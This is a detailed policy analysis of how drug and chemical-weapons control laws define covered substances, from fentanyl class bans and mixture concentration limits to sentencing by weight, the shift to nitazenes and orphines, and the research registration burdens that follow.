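DEA's definition is based on the premise that molecules with similar structures act similarly in the body. Drug researchers rely on the same premise, but it has exceptions. In 1985 the agency placed two of fentanyl's relatives, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, under emergency control because their structures resembled fentanyl's. It lifted the controls in 1986 after finding no evidence of abuse potential. The 2018 definition excludes both, but one advocacy group told GAO that prosecutors had since charged at least three people with Schedule I offenses involving benzylfentanyl.

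The best evidence for the definition is that by March 2021 the health department had evaluated 15 members of the class and found that all 15 were active opioids with high abuse potential. This shows that the class fits the drugs on the illegal market. It is much weaker evidence about the thousands of other members, because DEA had chosen the 15 from substances it had found in forensic laboratory reports, and sellers have no reason to stock an opioid that doesn't work.

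However, DEA had scheduled by name 31 relatives of fentanyl that would otherwise have met the definition, and five of them (16%) were in Schedule II because they had medical uses. One is remifentanil, which surgical patients receive for pain. This sample is also skewed, because a successful medicine is sure to get its own scheduling decision. But it shows that the structure described in the definition is shared by useful drugs as well as dangerous ones, and researchers worry that a future overdose treatment could have it too. Officials who find a harmless substance in the class have to use the ordinary process to remove it, because Congress left a faster one out of the 2025 Act.

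The Congressional Research Service reports the objection that the definition may cover inactive chemicals while missing dangerous opioids that are unrelated to fentanyl or that involve a modification outside the five. Both criticisms are right. For example, the definition misses the nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids with a different structure, and no definition based on fentanyl's structure would include them. The law can handle such omissions more easily than it can handle over-inclusion. Prosecutors can still use the Analogue Act against a drug that falls outside the class, though with a heavier burden of proof, whereas a harmless substance inside the class stays in Schedule I until somebody gathers the evidence to remove it.

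### British and Chinese versions

The DEA modeled its definition on a British one that has covered fentanyl's relatives since 1986. British lawyers call such definitions "generic definitions", and the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 has them for several drug families, including synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the effects of cannabis. As with the American class, the prosecution must prove a chemical's structure but not its effect.

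China announced its own class of fentanyl-related substances in April 2019, to take effect that May. US officials told GAO that the Chinese definition uses four structural relationships and the American one uses five, but that the Chinese definition is slightly broader and includes some fentanyl precursors. A structural definition with fewer clauses can therefore be broader, because breadth also depends on how much each clause allows. A precursor may have no effect on anyone who takes it, so a class that includes precursors is not limited to substances that act like fentanyl.

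### The British test of effect

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 covers any substance capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it, whether or not it resembles a listed drug. A substance has such an effect if it stimulates or depresses the central nervous system and so affects the person's mental functioning or emotional state. Because this definition would include caffeine and alcohol, the Act exempts them, along with nicotine, medicines, food, and drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. It bans making, importing and supplying the remaining substances, but simple possession is an offense only in prisons and similar institutions.

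Because a substance need only be "capable" of producing a psychoactive effect, prosecutors do not have to show that the seized packet affected anyone. An expert identifies the substance and then draws on published pharmacology, reports from users, or tests on cells that show which receptors it activates. But cell tests do not establish how an ordinary dose affects a person's mood. The government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs warned in 2015, while Parliament was considering the bill, that nobody could prove psychoactivity beyond doubt without evidence from human use, which is often missing for a new drug. American experts fill the same gap by extrapolation, although British prosecutors need to show only some psychoactive effect, not one substantially similar to a particular drug's.

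Courts have also had to decide what kind of effect counts. In 2016 ministers accepted the Advisory Council's view that "poppers", inhaled chemicals that widen the blood vessels, fell outside the Act because they affect the brain only indirectly. Two years later, in *R v Rochester*, a case about nitrous oxide (laughing gas), the Court of Appeal held that an indirect effect is enough. The ruling put the legal status of poppers in doubt, although the statute had not changed.

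The Act requires prosecutors to prove much less about the supplier's state of mind than in McFadden's case. A supplier is guilty if he or she knew, suspected or ought to have suspected that the substance was psychoactive, and was at least reckless about whether someone would take it for that effect. This is fair to a shop selling "legal highs", because the effect is what its customers are paying for, but a seller of an unusual herb or a solvent has less notice that a sale may be illegal. The Act has better coverage than any structural definition, because a seller can't avoid it by redesigning a molecule that must still have a psychoactive effect. However, it relies almost entirely on exemptions to avoid covering too much, so any harmless psychoactive product that Parliament did not think of is illegal to sell for consumption.

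### A class defined by a receptor

A US bill, the Modernizing Drug Enforcement Act of 2019, used a narrower functional definition. It would have added "mu opioid receptor agonists" to Schedule I. These are drugs that activate the mu opioid receptor, the protein through which morphine, heroin and fentanyl relieve pain and slow breathing. Congress did not pass the bill.

Such a class would include the nitazenes despite their different structure. It would exclude naloxone, which resembles some opioids but reverses overdoses by blocking the receptor. In both cases, it would match the danger better than the five modifications do. But the class would also include morphine, and Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, so the definition would need an exception for medicines that officials have placed elsewhere. It would also include loperamide, a common diarrhea remedy that activates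 the same receptor in the gut but barely reaches the brain at normal doses.

Drugs also differ in how strongly they activate the receptor. Buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, activates it only partly. Unless the law specifies how strong the activation must be, courts have to decide. Specifying a figure turns the definition into a threshold, and laboratories then argue over which test to use.

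Congress had already used receptors in a more limited way in 2012, when it scheduled synthetic cannabinoids. Its definition covers only chemicals that belong to one of five structural classes and act at the cannabinoid receptor. Chemicals in those classes that don't act at the receptor are therefore legal, but prosecutors have to prove both structure and activity, and the definition doesn't cover drugs outside the five classes.

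Health officials told GAO that adding a similar test of activity to the fentanyl class would have left fewer substances to remove from control later, because the class would have covered only substances already shown to be dangerous. DEA had considered such a test in 2018 but defined the class by structure alone, to give people fair notice of what was controlled. With an activity test, nobody could have known whether a new substance was controlled until somebody tested it.

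## When does a diluted or mixed chemical still count?

Control lists name pure substances, but companies mostly sell and store mixtures. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas listed in Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, is also a solvent for inks and dyes. If a list covered only the pure chemical, anyone could evade it by adding a little water. But officials enforcing a list that covered every product with a trace of the chemical would spend their time on goods that nobody could turn into a weapon or a drug.

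Some laws exempt a chemical once it is diluted enough, while others control the whole mixture if it contains any trace of the chemical. With either approach, lawmakers have to decide whether it matters that someone could recover the chemical from the mixture, whether to measure its concentration or its total amount, and whether to add up separate batches.

### Limits under the Chemical Weapons Convention

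Under the Convention text from the OPCW, states generally need not declare mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, unless the chemical's "ease of recovery" and total weight pose a risk to the treaty's aims. The Convention contains no figure for mixtures, so member states had to agree on the numbers later.

Until states agreed on concentration limits, governments applied different national rules, as the OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations, Including in Mixtures* (1999) acknowledged. Under that decision, a site must declare a mixture only if both the amount and the concentration of the chemical exceed a limit. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2 and 3* (2000) then set the concentration limit at 30% for Schedule 3 and for part B of Schedule 2, which contains precursors.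 Part A of Schedule 2 contains three toxic chemicals, amiton, PFIB and BZ. States did not agree on a limit for these until the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009), 12 years after the treaty took effect.

| Chemical | No declaration for mixtures at or below | Yearly amount above which a site must declare | Yearly amount above which inspectors may visit |
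|---|---|---|---|
| BZ (Schedule 2A) | 1%, or 10% if the yearly amount is below 10 kg | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Amiton, PFIB (Schedule 2A) | 1%, or 10% if the yearly amount is below 1 tonne | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | 30% | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30% | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Once a mixture is over the concentration limit, only the listed chemical in it counts toward the yearly amount. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, a guide for national authorities, gives the example of 100 tonnes of a mixture that is 40% triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical. A state reports this as 40 tonnes.

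Suppose a factory uses 10 tonnes of a thiodiglycol solution in a year. At a concentration of 31%, the solution holds 3.1 tonnes of thiodiglycol, all of which counts, so the factory must declare it. At 29%, none of the thiodiglycol counts, even though the solution holds 2.9 tonnes, nearly three times the amount that normally requires a declaration. Adding only about 0.7 tonnes of solvent would dilute the 31% solution to 29%.

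The guide closes part of this gap by treating dilution as "processing", which is declarable for Schedule 2 chemicals. A plant that dilutes 3.1 tonnes of thiodiglycol therefore has to report it, but customers who buy the weaker solution do not. For Schedule 3 chemicals, only production triggers a site declaration, so a customer could dilute one without reporting anything.

The 30% limit also takes no account of total weight, although the treaty lists it as one of the two things that matter. A thousand tonnes of solution at 29% would hold 290 tonnes of the chemical, and none of it would count. The Schedule 2A limit is better here because between 1% and 10% the exemption depends on the yearly amount. Both limits use concentration as a proxy for ease of recovery, but it is not a very good one, since a weak solution in water may be easier to separate than a stronger mixture in a hardened resin.

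### Why the United States lowered one limit in 2023

Until July 2023, US companies counted a Schedule 2 chemical only if it made up at least 30% of a mixture. On July 3, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, lowered the threshold to 10% for Schedule 2A and left it at 30% for Schedule 2B. According to its Federal Register notice, *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, the change brought US rules closer to the 2009 guidelines. The bureau could not lower the threshold to 1% because a 1998 statute forbids routine reporting or inspection of Schedule 2 mixtures below 10%.

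The notice illustrates the new limit with PFIB, a toxic gas. A plant that handles 130 kilograms of PFIB in a 12% mixture must declare all 130 kilograms, because the amount exceeds 100 kilograms. If the same 130 kilograms are in an 8% mixture, the plant counts none of it. The 2009 guidelines would also exempt this second plant. A plant that handled 2 tonnes of PFIB a year at 8% would be exempt under the US rule but not under the 2009 guidelines, because 2 tonnes is over the inspection amount.

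The bureau expected the change to create few, if any, new reporting duties. Amiton and BZ are defense articles under US law, so their makers already register and keep records. PFIB is a waste product from making fluoromonomers, the building blocks of plastics such as Teflon, and the plants that make fluoromonomers already declare themselves as producers of unscheduled organic chemicals. The estimate is plausible, but the bureau skipped the usual public comment period, so companies had no chance to dispute it. Because these producers were already registered or declared, the lower limit probably gave inspectors little new information.

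### Exempt mixtures of drug ingredients

US drug law began with a much broader exemption. A 1988 act required companies to keep records on chemicals used to make illegal drugs but exempted all mixtures, and traffickers bought mixtures instead. In 1993 Congress reversed the default, making every mixture containing a listed chemical subject to control unless the DEA exempted it. The DEA could exempt a mixture only if nobody could easily use it to make a drug or readily recover the listed chemical from it.

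The new default took years to have any effect. According to the Federal Register's *Exemption of Chemical Mixtures Containing the List I Chemicals Ephedrine, N-Methylephedrine, N-Methylpseudoephedrine* (2003), the DEA proposed rules in October 1994 and withdrew them that December after industry raised concerns. It proposed rules again in 1998 and kept treating all mixtures as exempt until it finished them. Its first final limits, in 2003, covered six ingredients of methamphetamine and related drugs. The only mixtures of these chemicals the agency knew of were dietary supplements made from the ephedra plant. It had proposed a 2% limit for ephedrine and pseudoephedrine but settled on 5% after manufacturers objected to the burden.

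That 5% limit no longer applies. The eCFR's *Exempt chemical mixtures*, which gives the regulation as it stood in June 2026, does not exempt any mixture of ephedrine or pseudoephedrine because of its concentration, though separate rules govern cold medicines that contain them. The same is true of 19 of the 42 entries for List I, the group of chemicals most important to drug makers, including several ingredients of fentanyl. The system was designed to exempt diluted chemicals, but for almost half of its main list it now has something close to a trace rule. The other limits range from 0.1% to 80%.

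For several entries, including hydrochloric acid, the regulation does not treat a solution in water or another inert liquid as a mixture, so diluting the chemical this way does not exempt it from control. The Convention's guidelines contain no such exception.

Some products, such as finished paints, are exempt at any concentration of the listed chemical. Manufacturers of other products can apply for an exemption through the procedure in the eCFR's *Exemption of chemical mixtures; application*. They must disclose the full composition and explain why nobody could easily misuse the mixture or recover the listed chemical. This is the only part of the system that tests recovery directly. Twelve manufacturers appear on the list of approved products, which includes a hoof dressing, a baby cough syrup, and blood and urine samples with tiny amounts of ephedrine. An approval covers only the company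 that applied, so a competitor with an identical formula must apply separately. The DEA can withdraw any exemption if it finds that people are diverting the product.

### When any trace counts

For finished drugs, Congress mostly took the opposite approach. The 1970 act that created the US drug schedules put any mixture containing "any quantity" of LSD in Schedule I. Since 1986, sentences have also depended on the weight of the whole mixture.

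The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chapman v. United States* (1991). Richard Chapman and two other men had sold 1,000 doses of LSD on ten sheets of blotter paper. The LSD alone weighed about 0.05 grams, but with the paper it weighed 5.7 grams. The law set a minimum sentence of five years for one gram or more of a "mixture or substance containing a detectable amount" of LSD. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the paper's weight counted toward that threshold.

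The defendants' brief showed what this did to sentences for selling 100 doses under the federal sentencing guidelines of the time:

| Carrier | Weight including LSD | Sentence in months |
|---|---|---|
| None (pure LSD) | 5 milligrams | 10–16 |
| Gelatin capsule | 225 milligrams | 27–33 |
| Blotter paper | 1.4 grams | 63–78 |
| Sugar cubes | 227 grams | 188–235 |

The weight per dose varied even among dealers who used paper, from 5.5 to 15.4 milligrams in the cases the justices cited. A gram of LSD on paper is therefore about 180 doses with the lightest paper and 65 with the heaviest, compared with 20,000 doses for a gram of pure LSD.

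Chief Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion relied first on the statute's wording. For two other drugs, PCP and methamphetamine, Congress had set separate limits for the pure drug and for mixtures, so it evidently knew how to write a pure-weight rule. The majority also thought the result was rational because Congress wanted to punish street dealers severely even though they handle small amounts of pure drug, and weighing everything avoids arguments about how much drug the paper held. Dealers could also choose a lighter carrier to reduce their sentences. Justice Stevens, in dissent, called the consequences "bizarre". One dose on a sugar cube was enough to trigger the five-year minimum, while a manufacturer's 19,999 pure doses fell just short of the amount required.

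The dissent's argument is stronger for LSD, which dealers sell by the dose. The majority's reasoning fits heroin better, because dealers add fillers to it and sell it by weight, but it still produces large distortions. Under the same statute, 100 grams of a heroin mixture brings a five-year minimum sentence. At 1.2% purity, a figure from one of the cases the majority cited, that mixture contains 1.2 grams of heroin, yet 99 grams of pure heroin falls below the threshold.

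The justices did limit what counts as a mixture. A glass vial or a car does not count, because the drug is easy to separate from it. Ease of separation has the opposite effect under the DEA's exemption test, where a precursor stays controlled if someone can readily recover it. The two laws address different harms. A precursor has to be extracted before anyone can use it, while a drug user swallows the LSD and the paper together.

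In 1993 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, stopped counting the weight of the paper that carries LSD and assigned each dose a standard weight of 0.4 milligrams. This did not settle whether the paper counted toward the mandatory minimums, which Congress had set by statute. In one case, described in a petition by the U.S. Department of Justice, a man with an earlier drug conviction received a 20-year minimum for 14,200 doses that weighed 101 grams with the paper. At the average dose of 0.05 milligrams, the LSD alone would have weighed about 0.7 grams, too little for even the five-year minimum. An appeals court vacated the sentence. The department argued in another brief that the Commission had no authority to redefine the statute's words, and the Supreme Court agreed in *Neal v. United States* in 1996.

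A law can also loosen control of a diluted drug without removing it, as the rules for codeine do. Codeine on its own is in Schedule II. A cough medicine with no more than 200 milligrams of codeine per 100 milliliters is in Schedule V, the least restrictive schedule, if it also contains a useful amount of a non-narcotic active ingredient. The limit applies to the concentration of codeine, not the total amount. A 120-milliliter bottle at the limit holds 240 milligrams, and ten bottles hold 2.4 grams, all still in Schedule V. The rule works if people take ordinary doses, but some people drink much more to get high.

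### What to add together

A company could stay below a quantity limit by splitting its stock into batches, so the Convention adds up a whole year's activity at a plant. The concentration test comes first, however, and batches below that limit are left out of the total, no matter how many there are. Two further examples in the 2023 Federal Register notice show the effect. A plant that makes 800 kilograms of pure thiodiglycol and another 300 kilograms in a 32% mixture has a total of 1,100 kilograms and must declare. If a plant processes the same amounts but the mixture is only 25%, its total is 800 kilograms and it doesn't have to declare.

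Drafters also have to decide whether to add up the concentrations of related chemicals. Under the US rules for the Convention, companies test each chemical separately, so a mixture that is 25% one Schedule 2B precursor and 25% another is not counted. The drug rules in the eCFR are stricter about some groups. For exports of five common solvents, including acetone and toluene, companies add the concentrations and compare the sum with a limit of 35%. A mixture containing 20% acetone and 20% toluene is therefore regulated, although neither would reach the limit alone. Drafters of AI laws must similarly decide whether to add up the computing power used for successive versions of a model.

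Totals from different countries are comparable only if every country leaves out the same mixtures. States report their yearly imports and exports of scheduled chemicals, and OPCW staff compare the two sides of each trade. If the exporting state counts a 20% mixture and the importing state does not, the figures won't match even though nothing has gone missing. The 2017 revision of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* reports that around a third of all transfers produced mismatches, and that these involved more than 160,000 tonnes in 2010, over half of world trade in these chemicals. It lists differing concentration limits as one of several likely causes, along with clerical errors and shipments that leave in one year and arrive in the next, but does not estimate how much each contributes. A real diversion would be hard to spot among so many mismatches with innocent causes.

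## Do bans on whole drug families stop evasion?

People can get outside a definition by diluting a chemical or redesigning the molecule. Legislators wrote class bans on drugs to stop the redesign, but a class ban does not cover all the other options open to a seller whose product becomes illegal.

| What sellers can do | Example | Can a class ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the molecule within the family | Replace one fentanyl analogue with another | Yes, if the definition includes the new variant |
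| Switch to another family | Sell nitazenes instead of fentanyl analogues | No, it takes a new ban |
| Change suppliers or starting materials | Make fentanyl in Mexico from imported precursors | Only if the other country has a ban too, or the definition includes the precursors |

The United States banned fentanyl's relatives as a class in 2018. China has banned three opioid families: fentanyl's relatives in 2019, the nitazenes in 2025 and the orphines in 2026. After the bans on the first two families, US reports of the banned drugs fell and reports of other drugs rose. Other things changed at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the bans caused these shifts.

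### Fentanyl analogues in US laboratories

The DEA runs a database of the drugs that forensic laboratories identify in samples from police seizures and undercover purchases. GAO used it to count reports of fentanyl analogues that the DEA had not scheduled by name when the samples arrived. These reports fell by 89% after the class order of February 2018, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019.

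Much of this fall comes from a change in what was counted. Shortly before the class order, the DEA scheduled 11 analogues by name, which kept them out of the class and therefore out of the count. Laboratories reported them 2,633 times in 2018 and 2,432 in 2019, or 5,065 in all. Adding these back gives 5,852, only 17% below the figure for 2016 and 2017. The sum is rough, but it shows that the 11 analogues were still common on the illegal market up to two years after the DEA banned them by name.

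The number of new analogues is better evidence, because the relabeling does not affect it. The DEA identified 26 from the start of 2016 to January 2018, about one a month, and 12 in the next 30 months. The later ones were also rarer. Laboratories reported one older analogue, acryl fentanyl, 2,149 times in 2016 and 2017, more than four times the total number of reports for all 12 later ones.

GAO did not attribute either decline to the class order. It had only two years of data after the order, and the 11 named bans and China's 2019 ban came at around the same time. Officials also pointed to drug prices, laboratories' ability to detect new substances, and police priorities. DEA officials agreed that the named bans and foreign controls had probably helped but called the class order the main reason for the drop in new analogues.

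If the order worked, it worked by deterrence, since federal prosecutors had used it in only eight cases by December 2020. Timothy Westlake, an emergency physician who designed a similar ban in Wisconsin, argues that deterrence was the aim. In testimony to a House subcommittee, he called the results "incontrovertible" and said that the creation of new fentanyl-related substances had "ground to a halt" (Westlake, 2025, *Combatting Existing and Emerging Drug Threats*). On this view, few prosecutions are a sign that the ban stopped people from making the drugs.

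The testimony repeats the comparison of the two periods, with 758 reports where GAO has 787, and leaves out the 5,065. "Ground to a halt" is also too strong. The DEA's *Drug Cases Submitted to Participating Federal, State, and Local Laboratories* lists several fentanyl analogues, such as ortho-methylfentanyl, among the substances that US laboratories reported for the first time in 2025. A fairer claim is that the invention of new analogues slowed sharply, and that the class order is a likely reason.

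Westlake also says that the ban was never designed to stop fentanyl itself, which was already illegal to sell on the street. This limits what the ban could do for public health. Reports of all fentanyl analogues and related compounds, including precursors and the analogues scheduled by name, rose from 28,464 in 2016 and 2017 to 43,967 in the next two years. In 2025 laboratories reported fentanyl 132,210 times. Westlake credits the ban with saving thousands of lives, but bases this on the fall in deaths from new analogues, and some people who would have taken those analogues may have taken fentanyl instead.

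Sentencing data also leave unclear whether banning the whole class stops evasion. The number of people sentenced in federal courts for trafficking fentanyl analogues rose from 126 in fiscal year 2019 to 348 in 2024. But the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) explains that these figures generally do not separate analogues banned as part of the class from those scheduled by name.

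### Seizures from China and Mexico

China's class ban on fentanyl-related drugs took effect on May 1, 2019. Customs officers at US ports of entry made 352 seizures of fentanyl and its analogues from China in fiscal year 2018, and 10 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. Between the same two periods, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669.

Most of the fall came too early for the ban to have caused it directly. Monthly seizures from China dropped from 76 in December 2017 to three in May 2018, a year before the ban. GAO considered two main explanations. Chinese authorities had warned chemical companies that a ban was coming, though US officials could not say when the warning was given. The United States had also announced its own class order in December 2017 and was improving its screening of mail, partly with dogs trained to detect fentanyl. GAO could not separate these effects.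 Customs data also group fentanyl with its analogues, so they cannot show whether analogues in particular declined.

The direct trade from China almost disappeared from the seizure records. Of the last 10 seizures, four involved inactive substances that were not illegal, and three dated from 2017 but entered the database late. The total supply did not shrink in the same way. Average seizures from all countries rose from 66 a month to 92, and the annual weight of fentanyl that officers seized at ports of entry roughly doubled. Neither number accounts for purity, which was often more than 90% in parcels from China but averaged less than 10% in the larger Mexican loads.

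Justice Department officials told GAO they had no evidence that Chinese producers were still making the fentanyl that came through Mexico. Other officials said criminal groups in Mexico were making it from precursors imported from China and elsewhere. Laboratory tests on Mexican seizures found fentanyl itself more often than an analogue. This could be because new analogues no longer offered a legal advantage, or because production had shifted to Mexican groups that preferred fentanyl.

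### The move to precursors

China's class of fentanyl-related substances includes some precursors, but the government controls most others by name. In July 2025 it added 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone to its controls, according to *China* (2025), a notice from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. It also keeps a list of precursors that exporters need a license to ship to the United States, Mexico or Canada. Global Times' *China adds two drug precursor chemicals to export-control list* reports that this list grew from 16 to 18 chemicals in September 2026. These rules don't require a license for shipments to most other countries, so a buyer could try to route the chemicals through one of them.

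Small chemical changes can evade a list of named precursors, just as they can evade a list of named drugs. GAO describes "designer" precursors, which chemists create to get around existing controls and which usually have no legitimate use. In 2025, US laboratories first encountered 1-boc-4-hydroxypiperidine, a close chemical relative of one of the two precursors that China added to its controls that July. Xinhua's *La Chine durcit le contrôle des substances apparentées à l'orphine* (2026) reports that Chinese police have seized 27.7 tonnes of unlisted precursors since 2025, compared with 1.3 tonnes of new psychoactive substances. Weights of precursors and finished drugs are not directly comparable, but a class ban limited to finished opioids would not cover any of those precursors.

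Trade politics also affected the timing of these controls. *China adds chemicals to narcotics precursor list after Trump visit* (Reuters, in The Standard, 2026) reports that China tightened its precursor rules in November 2025, days after the United States agreed to trim tariffs partly in exchange for action on fentanyl, and again in May 2026, a week after another summit. China's class bans on nitazenes and orphines date from the same period of American pressure. Chinese police may have been enforcing all their drug laws more strictly, which would make any one ban look more effective than it was.

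### From fentanyl analogues to nitazenes

Chemists developed the nitazenes in the 1950s as painkillers, but no country approved them as medicines. Isotonitazene, the first of the current wave, came to UNODC's attention in 2019, the year of China's fentanyl ban. In The World's *Chinese suppliers are advertising nitazenes — more potent than fentanyl — online*, Bellingcat investigative journalist Jonathan Moens says that the variety of fentanyls in the United States dropped significantly after the ban, while the number of different nitazenes grew from four or five to about 26.

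Researchers differ in how confidently they link fentanyl bans to the rise of nitazenes. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* states that restrictions on fentanyl and its derivatives led to nitazenes, while *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* says only that class bans "have been associated with" new opioids from outside the fentanyl family. The weaker wording is safer because nitazenes did not replace fentanyl analogues everywhere. According to *Behavioural Effects and Naloxone Effectiveness With New Synthetic Opioids*, fentanyl analogues were never common in most of Europe, the United Kingdom or Australia. Yet nitazenes spread further than fentanyl analogues did, with 29 countries reporting nitazenes in 2024 and 18 reporting fentanyl analogues, according to UNODC's *The threat of nitazenes and orphines*. Chinese manufacturers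 who had lost the fentanyl trade may have looked for new customers abroad, but the ban can't explain why those customers wanted nitazenes.

The United States had no class ban on nitazenes, and sellers kept changing the molecule. Zhu, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2026) found that isotonitazene made up 97.7% of US nitazene reports in 2019. By 2024, metonitazene and protonitazene each accounted for about 30%. The DEA's *Public Safety Advisory* (2026) says that new nitazenes tend to appear when scheduling puts pressure on existing ones. The agency had reported 22 nitazenes since 2020 and had placed 21 in Schedule I. A bill to ban the whole class cleared a House committee in July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Three Latta measures pass Energy and Commerce Committee* (2026).

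China listed ten of the most widely used nitazenes in 2024 and banned the class on July 1, 2025. Using DEA data, *Beyond Nitazenes* (Moens, 2026) found that US laboratory reports of nitazenes almost halved in 2025, with drops from 761 to 188 in Ohio and from 190 to 85 in Florida. Experts told Moens that the two Chinese measures played a big role. *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026), by the Center for Forensic Science Research and Education, a US laboratory and research group, places the decline in late 2025, after the class ban.

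There are several rival explanations:

- **The growth had already stopped.** Zhu and colleagues counted 43 US reports in 2019 and 1,905 in 2024, but found no statistically significant increase after 2021.
- **Much of the fall was in one state.** If the national figure almost halved from 1,905, it fell by at most about 950, and Ohio alone accounts for 573 of that. Elsewhere the fall was about a third at most. A cut in Chinese supply should have affected every state, so something local probably happened in Ohio.
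- **Users may have turned against the drugs.** The National Drug Early Warning System, a US monitoring network, found fewer nonfatal nitazene overdoses along with growing dislike of nitazenes on Reddit, according to NDEWS's *Weekly Briefing Issue 256*.
- **The whole opioid market was shrinking.** US deaths involving synthetic opioids fell from about 47,700 in 2024 to an estimated 38,000 in 2025, according to figures in Berliner Zeitung's *Kampf gegen Fentanyl*. Dealers often mix nitazenes with fentanyl, so less fentanyl could mean fewer nitazene reports. But a 20% fall in deaths is much smaller than the fall in nitazene reports.

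In June 2026, Moens reported federal health data suggesting that deaths from nitazenes were still rising, with more than 1,100 confirmed so far. These data may be incomplete because death investigations take time and many laboratories do not routinely test for nitazenes.

China's measures probably did reduce the supply, given the timing and the fact that most nitazenes appear to come from there. The role of the class definition is much less clear, because a named ban on the ten most popular nitazenes could have caused much of the decline by itself. The class ban should have made a difference mainly by stopping replacements for those ten, and the early evidence on replacements is mixed. UNODC had recorded 30 nitazenes when the ban took effect and 34 by February 2026 (*Increasing nitazene and orphine analogues (synthetic opioids)*, 2026). Some of the four new drugs may have left the factory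 before July 2025, because laboratories often need months to identify a new drug.

### From nitazenes to orphines

Orphines are opioids with a different structure from both fentanyl and the nitazenes. The first to attract attention, brorphine, appeared in 2019, and several governments soon banned it. By February 2026, 14 countries had reported 11 orphines to UNODC, nine of them in 2024 and 2025. US laboratories reported orphines 17 times in 2024 and 165 times in 2025, according to Moens. The most common, cychlorphine, is about ten times as potent as fentanyl. By November 2026, overdoses involving orphines had killed 71 people in Tennessee.

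UNODC (2026) notes that detections of orphines rose after China's class ban on nitazenes, and takes this as a sign that the synthetic opioid market is shifting. Sellers may have switched families in response to the ban, although cychlorphine was already spreading in 2024, before the ban. China's listing of ten nitazenes that year may have been enough to start the switch, or manufacturers may have had other reasons. The EU Drugs Agency told Moens that low production costs, high potency and limited regulation in most countries may all have contributed. Laboratories have also become better at finding orphines because the reference samples they need are easier to get, which may explain part of the rise in detections.

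US reports of orphines rose by 148 in 2025, while reports of nitazenes fell by roughly 900, about six times as much. These counts may understate the supply of orphines, because their potency means one seizure can hold many more doses, and laboratories may be missing some. Still, the nitazene ban may have reduced the total supply of these opioids, even though some sellers switched to orphines.

CFSRE suggests that controls on brorphine sped up the creation of new orphines. The evidence is weaker than for fentanyl, because the new orphines appeared about four years after the controls, while fentanyl sellers took only months to bring out another analogue.

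China's class ban on orphines took effect on October 1, 2026, as Xinhua's *China tightens control over orphine-related substances* (2026) reported, so its effects are not yet visible. It covers substances closely related to two parent compounds. The United States still bans orphines one at a time. In August the DEA went ahead with an emergency ban on one called SR-17018, according to Students for Sensible Drug Policy's *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026). The EU Drugs Agency has seen more reports this year of another orphine, etodezitramide, and has linked it to 14 deaths in three member states.

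Peter Reuter, a criminologist at the University of Maryland, told Moens that there is "no particular reason to think that it will stabilise". Global counts support this so far. Countries reported a record 688 new psychoactive substances to UNODC in 2024, according to Aegis Sciences Corporation's *Novel Psychoactive Substances 2025* (2026). That total includes stimulants, cannabinoids and other drugs as well as opioids, and it tends to grow as more laboratories look for new substances.

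However, a count of substances gives an obscure opioid seized once the same weight as a drug that kills thousands. In 2025 US laboratories reported fentanyl about 800 times as often as all orphines together. The DEA considers nitazenes unlikely to replace fentanyl because they are harder to make, according to HSToday's *The Overdose Decline May Be Hiding the Next Synthetic Drug Threat*. The same article argues that new drugs can spread faster than laws and laboratory tests adapt, even if they never replace fentanyl. A class ban may push sellers toward substitutes that sell in smaller quantities because they are harder to make, but that are riskier per dose because they are stronger and fentanyl test strips do not detect them.

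## What do broad chemical controls cost lawful users?

A class ban also applies to people with no interest in selling drugs, such as a pharmacologist looking for an overdose treatment or a company that makes test kits. According to the Congressional Research Service, people may make, supply or possess a Schedule I substance only as part of a federally approved scientific study. Before 2018, a laboratory could usually work with an unlisted relative of fentanyl without registering, because the Analogue Act covers only substances intended for human consumption. After the class order, the laboratory needed permission, even if the substance had no effect on the body.

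### Permission to do research

Before researchers can apply to the DEA, they must meet the requirements of their own institution and state. An ethics board has to review any study with human participants, and boards may not meet often. The state may require a license and inspect the laboratory. Researchers then list the substances, amounts, locations and security arrangements in their DEA application.

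The DEA checks that the application is complete and sends it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges the project's scientific merit and the researcher's qualifications. The DEA then inspects the laboratory and checks the backgrounds of everyone who will handle the substance. Researchers must renew the registration every year and go through a similar process whenever they want a larger amount, another substance or a different protocol.

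GAO examined 28 applications to study fentanyl-related substances, submitted between February 2018 and January 2020. The DEA approved all of them.

| Stage | Legal time limit | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEA sends the complete application to the FDA | 7 days | 5 days | 75 days |
| FDA reviews it | 21 days, or 30 for studies on people | 29 days | 141 days |
| Whole federal review, from complete application to result | – | 56 days | 216 days |

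These 28 applicants were probably better prepared than most. Nineteen already had a registration for Schedule I research and were modifying it, and only nine wanted a new one. Half of the 28 applications were complete within two days, while DEA officials said that 70% of the registration applications they received in 2019 were incomplete at first. The 56 days are also counted only from when the application was complete.

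State and institutional approvals come before the federal review. Officials at the National Institutes of Health and some research organizations told GAO that the entire approval process can take more than a year for Schedule I substances in general. If so, the federal review is often the shorter part of the wait.

### Studies that nobody proposed

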